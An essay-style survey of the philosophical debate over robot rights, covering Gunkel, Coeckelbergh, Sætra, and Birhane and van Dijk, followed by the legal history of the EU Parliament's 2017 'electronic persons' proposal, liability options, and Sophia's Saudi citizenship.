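In *Robot Rights* (2018) and a companion article, Gunkel starts from David Hume's distinction between statements about what is and statements about what ought to be, as Leonardo's *Review of Robot Rights* explains. He therefore separates whether robots *can* have rights from whether they *should*. Answering yes or no to each question gives four positions. The ethicist Deborah Johnson, who holds one of them, regards robots as technologies that humans use, however interactive they become.

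| Can robots have rights? | Should they have them? | Holder | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Johnson | They are tools |
| Yes | Yes | Levy | A conscious robot would merit rights |
| Yes | No | Bryson | People should avoid creating anything to which they would owe duties |
| No | Yes | Darling | People's attachment to robots justifies legal protection |

Bryson's place in the table depends on what "can" means. Ignas Kalpokas, reviewing the book for the LSE Review of Books, explains that in her row, robots can have rights because a legislature could grant them by law. Bryson accepts that a society could confer moral patiency on robots, so she fits the row in this sense. But in Levy's row, "can" means that a robot could come to have the properties that merit rights. Bryson thinks existing robots have no such properties, so for those robots she belongs with Johnson.

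If a legislature can grant rights to anything it likes, it can grant them to a Pleo, so Darling's "no" also becomes a "yes" and her place in the table changes. The table works only if "can" changes meaning from row to row.

Bryson's "should not" is also awkward, because it concerns what manufacturers should build and leaves open what people would owe a robot that somebody built anyway. The label "can have rights but should not" therefore describes her policy fairly but is misleading about her view of a robot that could suffer.

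Gunkel rejects all four positions. His own draws on Emmanuel Levinas, a French philosopher who held that ethics comes before ontology, the study of what things are. For Levinas, another person's "face" interrupts us and demands a response before we know what sort of being we are dealing with. People usually assume the reverse, that they must find out what something is before deciding how to treat it. Gunkel extends Levinas's view to robots, asking how a particular robot comes to appear before someone and how that person decides to respond to it.

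Levinas gives a good account of why people must often respond before they know what they are responding to, but it is much less clear why they should go on responding in the same way after they have found out. If you hear what sounds like someone stumbling on a dark staircase, you reach out before you know who it is, and you would be a worse person if you stopped to check. If you then find that you have caught a falling coat stand, you let go, and nobody thinks you have done anything wrong.

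Levinas reserved the ethical relation for human beings. Gunkel says that one has to escape "the gravitational pull of Levinas's own anthropocentric interpretations". Coeckelbergh also departs from Levinas here, and adds that one must look beyond the meeting of two individuals to the language and culture that shape it. They are entitled to borrow Levinas's idea without his restriction, but the restriction also settled which beings have a face. Once they drop it they need another answer, and Coeckelbergh says only that whether a robot has a face is "precisely what is at stake".

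Coeckelbergh and Gunkel also disagree about how something enters the moral community. Gunkel treats this as a decision about whom to include. Coeckelbergh replies that nobody can simply declare or decide this, and that a sense of who belongs to "us" has to grow out of shared life.

### People whom nobody relates to

If relations confer moral status, then people whom a society shuns seem to lose theirs. A stateless man whose neighbours regard him as vermin has few good relations to draw on, yet he is the kind of person moral status ought to protect. The properties view avoids this problem, since it holds that what his neighbours do to him is wrong because he can suffer.

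Coeckelbergh has acknowledged the problem. In 2013 he wrote that some ways of seeing a being are better than others, though this has to be judged case by case, and he left the implications for human beings to further work. Later he imagined a citizen who has learned from propaganda that some group is less than human. The citizen meets a member of the group and begins to doubt the propaganda. Coeckelbergh argues that this doubt is enough reason to treat the stranger well, even if the citizen never comes to believe that all humans have equal worth.

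This would sometimes help, but it protects the stranger only if the two meet and the citizen feels the doubt. A camp guard who feels nothing would have no such reason to stop. Coeckelbergh suggests that people can use imagination to extend their concern to those they never meet, but the guard may also lack imagination. In the end, Coeckelbergh more or less accepts the objection. He says he personally believes people should always treat human beings well because they are human, and he offers the relational arguments as a fallback for when that belief fails.

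A follower of Levinas might say instead that the stateless man's face demands a response whether or not his neighbours give one, so shunning him is a failure to respond. That is the right verdict, but it means the demand exists before anyone accepts it. Something about the man must then explain why he makes this demand and the coat stand does not.

Coeckelbergh's later work also answers the complaint that the relational view gives no guidance. He names four conditions, any one of which is enough to give a robot some "indirect" moral standing:

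- Others would see a person who mistreated the robot as a bad person, or as a danger to people.
- Someone has become attached to it.
- Someone is playing or working with it, and the activity is worth continuing.
- Its users seriously doubt whether it has moral standing.

The widower's daughter could use this list. Her father is attached to the robot, so she should not wipe its memory without asking him. But every item on the list derives the robot's standing from the people around it, and Coeckelbergh adds that he does not see how robots could have any direct standing. In 2010 he had criticised indirect arguments for deriving standing in this way. He now offers practical guidance, but to do so he has moved most of the way to Darling's position.

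### Sætra's objections

In *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights* (2021), Henrik Skaug Sætra, a Norwegian scholar of technology and ethics, argues that Gunkel's objection to Darling, that she protects robots only for people's sake, also applies to Gunkel's own view. On the relational view, too, a robot gets its standing from how humans perceive and treat it, regardless of what happens inside it. Sætra adds that these relations are odd because they run only one way. The ethics of care and relational accounts of what people owe to animals require both sides to take part.

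Sætra grants that relationalists have given up the belief that only humans matter, but argues that they still make humans the source of everything else's value. He does not think a human-centred theory is necessarily bad, only that relationalists cannot criticise their opponents as anthropocentric when their own theory is too. Kalpokas makes the same criticism more briefly, arguing that an encounter with a robot still needs a human to experience it.

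Sætra also argues that the relational view still relies implicitly on properties. If you grow fond of one Paro and only actual relationships count, you owe something to that Paro and nothing to the identical one on the shop shelf. If the capacity to form relationships with people counts, you owe something to every Paro, but that capacity depends on the robot's own properties, such as its fur and its responsive movements. Joshua Gellers, a relationalist, accepts that properties must play some part. This seems sensible, though it brings back some of the problems the relational view was supposed to avoid.

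His last objection concerns the film *Cast Away*, in which a man stranded on an island befriends a volleyball. If moral standing depends on how the man experiences the relationship, the volleyball has it, and so does a child's security blanket. If it doesn't, somebody needs criteria for deciding which relationships count. Coeckelbergh can reply that moral standing comes in degrees and that a volleyball would have very little, but the castaway is far more attached to the ball than most people are to any robot, so on a purely relational measure it should have a lot.

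### Relations without robot rights

In *Robot Rights?* (2020), Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist then in Dublin, and Jelle van Dijk, a design researcher at Twente, also start from relations but reach the opposite conclusion. They agree with Coeckelbergh that people live through their bodies, among other people and with tools, rather than as detached minds looking out at a world of objects. A blind person's cane, for example, works as an extension of the body. Birhane and van Dijk think that a robot, like the cane, is part of how people relate to the world and to one another, so it is not another party to whom people could relate. On their view, it makes no more sense to deny a robot rights than to grant them.

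Birhane and van Dijk illustrate this with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed that they were giving electric shocks to a screaming man. The man was an actor and came to no harm, but one participant was so shaken that he checked the death notices in the local paper. Birhane and van Dijk compare a robot to the actor, arguing that someone who abuses a robot may damage themselves or society but does the robot no injustice.

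The comparison works for a Pleo, but it cannot show that every robot is like Milgram's actor. The actor was unharmed only because he felt no shocks, and whether a future machine might feel something is the point in dispute. Birhane and van Dijk doubt that any machine ever will. They accept that animals are the kind of being that can have rights, and they ground being human in "lived embodied experience". Such experience looks very much like a property, so their account of relations gives less reason to exclude robots than they suggest.

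They make a stronger case against Gunkel's and Coeckelbergh's habit of listing robots after slaves and women as the next group awaiting emancipation. They argue that slavery was wrong because owners used people as instruments. A robot is a clear example of an instrument, so in their view adding it to the list degrades the people already on it.

The critics' main charge is that the debate distracts from harm to people. They argue that philosophers discuss imaginary machines while companies sell real ones that discriminate, erode privacy and depend on exploited labour, and that the people with the least power suffer most. Birhane and van Dijk even say that debating robot rights contributes to this harm. The subject may well get more attention than it deserves, but it is harder to show that a philosopher who stopped writing about robots would turn to biased software instead. Sætra replies that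 critics make the same complaint about environmental ethics, as if all research had to go to whatever they consider most important.

Birhane and van Dijk developed the case with the legal scholar Frank Pasquale in *Debunking robot rights metaphysically, ethically, and legally*, which appeared in 2024. Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), had listed the paper as submitted. The three compare robot rights to the rights of corporations and warn that robot rights could shield the makers of harmful machines from legal accountability. This argument is stronger than the one about distraction because it identifies a way the harm could happen. It applies to legal personhood, though, not to the more modest idea that a person might owe a robot some consideration. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) continues the complaint about neglected harms in a milder form and does not reject research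 into the moral status of machines.

In an essay for his publisher, *2020: The Year of Robot Rights* (2020), Gunkel wrote that the subject was getting the attention he believed it deserved. In his next book, *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023), he argues that robots are neither persons nor things, and that the fault lies in a system that sorts everything into those two categories. This may answer Birhane and van Dijk's claim that robots are plainly tools. It does not answer their worry about accountability, since a company could avoid responsibility for its product by claiming that it was not quite a thing.

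*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) builds on Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's relational view to propose a framework for the moral standing of AI. It cites evidence that the public already judges the matter by relationships and behaviour rather than by verified consciousness. The public may well judge this way, but, as with the hexbug study, people's habits of judgment can be mistaken. The paper also cites Moosavi (2024), who argues that advances in machine learning bring AI no closer to having "a good of one's own", meaning that things could go well or badly for the machine itself.

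## Legal status: the European Parliament's electronic persons and Sophia's Saudi citizenship

In 2017 two public authorities addressed the legal status of robots, but neither found that any robot had interests of its own. In February the European Parliament asked whether the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons" that pay for the damage they do. In October Saudi Arabia announced at an official conference that a robot called Sophia was now a citizen. The Parliament was worried about compensation, and the Saudi announcement looks like publicity, though people often cite both as steps towards robot rights.

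### The gap the Parliament saw

Suppose a nursing home buys a robot that lifts residents out of bed and adjusts its grip and speed as it learns from each lift. After eight months it lowers a resident too fast and breaks her hip. Her treatment costs €60,000, and the fall ruins an €800 hearing aid. She would normally claim compensation from whoever had been careless. But the home followed the manual, the manufacturer tested the robot thoroughly, and neither could have predicted what the robot would learn.

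EU law already gave the resident another route to compensation. A 1985 directive made manufacturers liable for defective products even if they had taken every care. But she would have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury. The manufacturer could still avoid liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after the sale, or that nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of the time. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution of 16 February, concluded that such rules would not be enough for robots that learn from their own experience and behave unpredictably.

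The resolution overstates the problem when it says that the traditional rules would fail to identify who must pay when a robot makes autonomous decisions. It also accepts that the law could hold manufacturers, operators, owners or users strictly liable, meaning liable without fault. If the law made owners strictly liable and the nursing home owned the robot, the home would have to pay, and nobody would need to understand how the robot had learned. Proving a defect remained difficult, as did deciding which of several blameless parties should bear the cost.

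### From the draft to the resolution

Mady Delvaux, a socialist member from Luxembourg, wrote the first draft for the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. The text she put before the Parliament on 31 May 2016 asked the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, to explore making the most sophisticated robots electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations". The obligations included making good any damage they caused, but she didn't list the rights. Lincoln Daily News' *Europe's robots to become 'electronic* (2016) reported that the German engineering association VDMA found the proposals too complicated and too early.

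The adopted paragraph, 59(f), refers to electronic persons "responsible for making good any damage they may cause", only "in the long run", and does not mention rights. The wording changed in committee. Parltrack, a website that collects the Parliament's documents, lists five amendments to this point, including one that would have called the new status merely a possibility. The committee approved its text in January 2017 by 17 votes to two with two abstentions, according to Verdict. The version Delvaux submitted on 27 January as *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) already has the final wording, so the mention of rights had been removed before the full Parliament voted.

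The committee also reversed a sentence about human responsibility, though this change got far less attention. Under the draft, the more autonomous a robot was, the lower other parties' responsibility should be. A manufacturer could have reduced its liability by selling a less predictable machine. Under paragraph 56 of the resolution, more autonomy means greater responsibility for whoever trained the robot, and responsibility must lie with a human "at least at the present stage". An amendment with the words "always" and "never a robot" would have ruled out robot responsibility permanently, but that wording was not adopted.

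Paragraph 59(f) was only the last of six options that the Parliament asked the Commission to study. The other five concerned compulsory insurance, compensation funds, limited liability and a public register of robots. When Delvaux opened the debate on 15 February, she said that robots are not human beings and that nobody was proposing to treat them as such (European Parliament, 2017). The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics* summarises a reply in the same debate that EU rules on machinery and product safety already applied to robots.

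Official sources give different counts of the vote. The European Parliament's (2017) press release from that afternoon and Insurance Journal (2017) both give 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. *Civil law rules on robotics*, the summary in the Parliament's legislative database, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. The minutes in the Official Journal of the European Union (2017) confirm that the resolution passed but give the figures only in an annex. Both counts exceed the 376 votes the resolution needed, a majority of all 751 members.

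Delvaux was unhappy with the result because the Parliament rejected her draft's call for governments to consider a general basic income in case robots took people's jobs. She blamed a "coalition of the right" that refused an open debate, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* reported.

### Who would pay for the broken hip

The options treat the resident's claim differently:

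| Option | Who pays her | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | Premiums from the manufacturer or the nursing home |
| Compensation fund | The fund, if no policy covers the accident | Fees from manufacturers, owners and others, paid at sale or over the robot's life |
| Electronic personhood | The robot, from assets held in its name | Whatever people have put there |

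A lifting robot has no salary or savings, so a judgment against it is worth only as much as the assets behind it. Under Delvaux's draft, the fund would cover uninsured damage and could also receive investments, donations and payments to robots for their services. The nursing home might pay €2 into it for every hour the robot worked, and the resident could collect from the balance. The committee removed that passage, so under the adopted text the robot's money would presumably come from the same manufacturers and owners who would otherwise pay premiums.

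If the robot had only €20,000, the resident would be €40,000 short of the compensation owed for her hip. But except in cases of property damage, paragraph 52 of the resolution forbids lawmakers to restrict compensation just because a non-human caused the harm. They could therefore cap her claim for the hearing aid, which counts as property, but not for the hip, and would have to find a person or company to pay the other €40,000. For the injuries that matter most, making the robot a legal person would give the victim another defendant to sue but no additional money.

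### The open letter of April 2018

Nathalie Nevejans, a French law professor, had criticised the draft in a 2016 study commissioned by the European Parliament. She noted that the draft did not base legal personality on a claim that robots are conscious, but she objected to treating a machine without thoughts or a will of its own as a legal actor. In April 2018 she led an open letter to the Commission opposing electronic personhood. About 156 specialists in robotics, AI, law and ethics had signed it when Politico reported on it that month, and 257 had signed by June.

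The signatories denied that it would be impossible to prove liability for damage by self-learning robots. They thought this belief came from overrating even the most advanced machines, with help from science fiction and "a few recent sensational press announcements". They then went through three existing kinds of legal status and rejected each:

- If robots had the status of a human being, they would acquire human rights, such as rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, which would conflict with the rights of people.
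- If they had the status of a company, there would have to be human beings behind them to represent and direct them, and the signatories said that a robot has none.
- A trust, in which one party manages property for another, would still need a human trustee who was ultimately responsible.

The first objection doesn't apply to the resolution, which proposed no human rights for robots. The second is stronger, since a company can act only through its directors and employees. But legislators could require every electronic person to have a human administrator. The Parliament had also expressly asked whether robots might need a new legal category, and showing that the existing ones don't fit doesn't answer that question. The third objection comes closest to the real difficulty. If a human must act for the robot anyway, it is hard to see why the robot needs its own legal personality.

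Delvaux replied that the Parliament had asked only for a study of all the options. That describes paragraph 59 fairly, but it describes her own draft less accurately, since the draft had proposed giving robots rights. She told Politico that she was not sure legal personality was a good idea, but was increasingly convinced that existing law was inadequate for self-learning machines.

### A shield for the people behind the robot

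Joanna Bryson and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, made a more damaging case in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They accept that a legislature could make a robot a legal person, with only some of the rights and duties that people have, but ask whether doing so would serve the purposes of the legal system, above all protecting human beings.

"Of, for, and by the people: the legal lacuna of synthetic persons", a 2017 paper by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, argues that making robots legal persons would do more harm than good. Bryson had argued in 2010 that treating robots as responsible lets their makers escape responsibility, and the 2017 paper describes a legal way of doing this. A manufacturer could put each lifting robot on the market as a separate legal person with €20,000 in assets, and direct anyone with a larger claim to the robot. A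 robot would also be a poor defendant, because it might own nothing and a court could not deter it with the threat of disgrace or prison.

One of their precedents is the case of the International Tin Council, an organisation of governments that supported the price of tin. The council ran out of money in 1985 and left enormous debts. Its creditors sued the member governments, but the English courts held that the debts belonged to the council, which was a separate legal person. If sovereign states could avoid liability through an organisation they had created, a robot manufacturer could surely try to do the same through a robot with legal personality.

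The best defence of a limited legal status also starts from companies, which few people want to abolish even though they can shield their owners from liability too. A nursing home's robot may combine one firm's arms, another's sensors and a third's software, and the home may have trained it further. An injured resident would have to work out which of them to sue. If the robot were an electronic person, she could sue it alone, find its assets through a registration number, and leave the firms to divide the cost among themselves. Gerhard Wagner, a German professor of private law, takes this possibility seriously in *Robot, Inc.* (2019), but recognises that electronic persons would need minimum capital or insurance to stop their makers from pushing the risk onto victims.

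With that safeguard, the defence largely answers the charge of shielding, but the insurance then provides nearly all the benefit. A law requiring the nursing home to insure the robot, compensate the resident and settle any dispute with its suppliers afterwards would give her the same single defendant without creating a new kind of person. Limited personality might make more sense for machines that negotiate and sign contracts, which the resolution also mentions. Even then, a court could treat the contract as binding on whoever deployed the machine. The status would be useful only if a machine had no owner or operator to hold to account, and a legislature worried about accountability would do better to forbid such machines.

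### What the EU did instead

The Commission did not have to follow the Parliament's request, but it had to give reasons if it refused. Parltrack records a formal response in 2017. No directive on robots followed, and the Commission's AI strategy of April 2018 did not propose creating electronic persons.

In November 2019 a Commission expert group on liability and new technologies reported that autonomous systems did not need legal personality. The group argued that harm caused by even fully autonomous technology can generally be traced to risks that existing people or companies should bear. It added that an electronic person would need its own funds, which would in effect cap liability, and that victims would then try to bypass the cap by pursuing the people behind the machine. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant make a similar argument.

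In October 2020 Parliament came to the same view, concluding in a resolution on civil liability for AI that AI systems did not need legal personality, since someone has nearly always built, deployed or interfered with them. It proposed making operators of high-risk systems strictly liable, for up to €2 million in cases of death or injury. The Commission proposed a milder directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

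The EU did change its law on defective products. A directive adopted in 2024 expressly treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to govern earlier ones. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after the sale. They can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. The resident with the broken hip would therefore have a better claim against the manufacturer than she had in 2017, but still no claim against the robot. However, member states may still let manufacturers argue in their defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

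The American states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have gone further and passed laws that rule out AI personhood in advance. An Ohio bill of 2025 would also declare AI systems "nonsentient", although whether they are sentient is a factual question that legislation cannot settle.

### Sophia in Riyadh

Sophia is a humanoid robot that the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics first switched on in 2016. On 25 October 2017 it appeared at the Future Investment Initiative, a conference in Riyadh where the Saudi government was seeking foreign investors. The journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed it on stage and then announced that it had received the first Saudi citizenship for a robot. Sophia replied that it was "very honored and proud".

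Saudi officials publicised Sophia's citizenship but did not explain its legal effect or publish a decree setting out the robot's rights or duties. Nobody has shown that it gained any. A citizen can normally hold a passport, own property and go to court. Sophia remained the property of Hanson Robotics, whose staff could switch it off, ship it abroad or take it apart without Saudi permission.

The status of electronic person would have been almost the reverse of Sophia's citizenship, carrying a duty to pay compensation but no honours or stated rights. The proposal makes sense only if courts could enforce that duty, and it can be judged by whether victims would be paid. There is no similar test for Sophia's citizenship, because nobody's legal position seems to have depended on it. Neither the Parliament nor the Saudi government claimed to have found that a robot could suffer or be wronged.

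Ben Goertzel, then chief scientist at Hanson Robotics, told The Verge in November 2017 that Sophia ran on different software for different occasions. For speeches the robot recited a script, and in conversation it mostly chose prepared replies to match what people had said. He said that none of this was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human thought, but he thought a smiling robot face helped the public feel that such AI was possible.

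Roboticists and AI researchers objected to exactly that effect. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, said that Sophia was to AI what conjuring is to real magic. Bryson told The Verge that the citizenship was "obviously bullshit" and asked how it would affect people to think they could buy a citizen. Her objection is more interesting because it would still apply if Hanson Robotics built a much cleverer robot, whereas LeCun's would lose its force. An owner could still buy the cleverer robot and turn it off, and a status that allows both is a poor model for human citizenship.

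Other critics compared Sophia's treatment with that of women, migrant workers and non-Muslims in Saudi Arabia. The robot had appeared without a headscarf or a male guardian. Saudi women at the time needed a guardian's permission to travel abroad or marry, and a Saudi woman with a foreign husband could not pass on her nationality as a Saudi man could. Millions of migrant workers lived under a sponsorship system that tied them to their employers, with little prospect of citizenship however long they stayed. Ali al-Ahmed, director of the Institute for Gulf Affairs in Washington, told Newsweek that Saudi law did not allow non-Muslims to become citizens, and asked whether Sophia had converted to Islam.

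This criticism does not depend on any theory about robots. Someone who believed that a future robot could deserve citizenship could still object to a government giving it to a machine that had no use for it while withholding it from people who badly needed it. The announcement is also a concrete example of the distraction Birhane and van Dijk complain about, since it brought Saudi Arabia admiring headlines about technology, though it also drew a good deal of attention to the guardianship rules.

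David Hanson, the founder of Hanson Robotics, answered in December 2017 that Sophia was using its position to speak up for women's rights in Saudi Arabia. The robot did make such statements, but it recited scripts and prepared replies and had no opinions of its own. The advocate was Hanson Robotics, which could have criticised the guardianship rules in its own name without accepting citizenship for its product.
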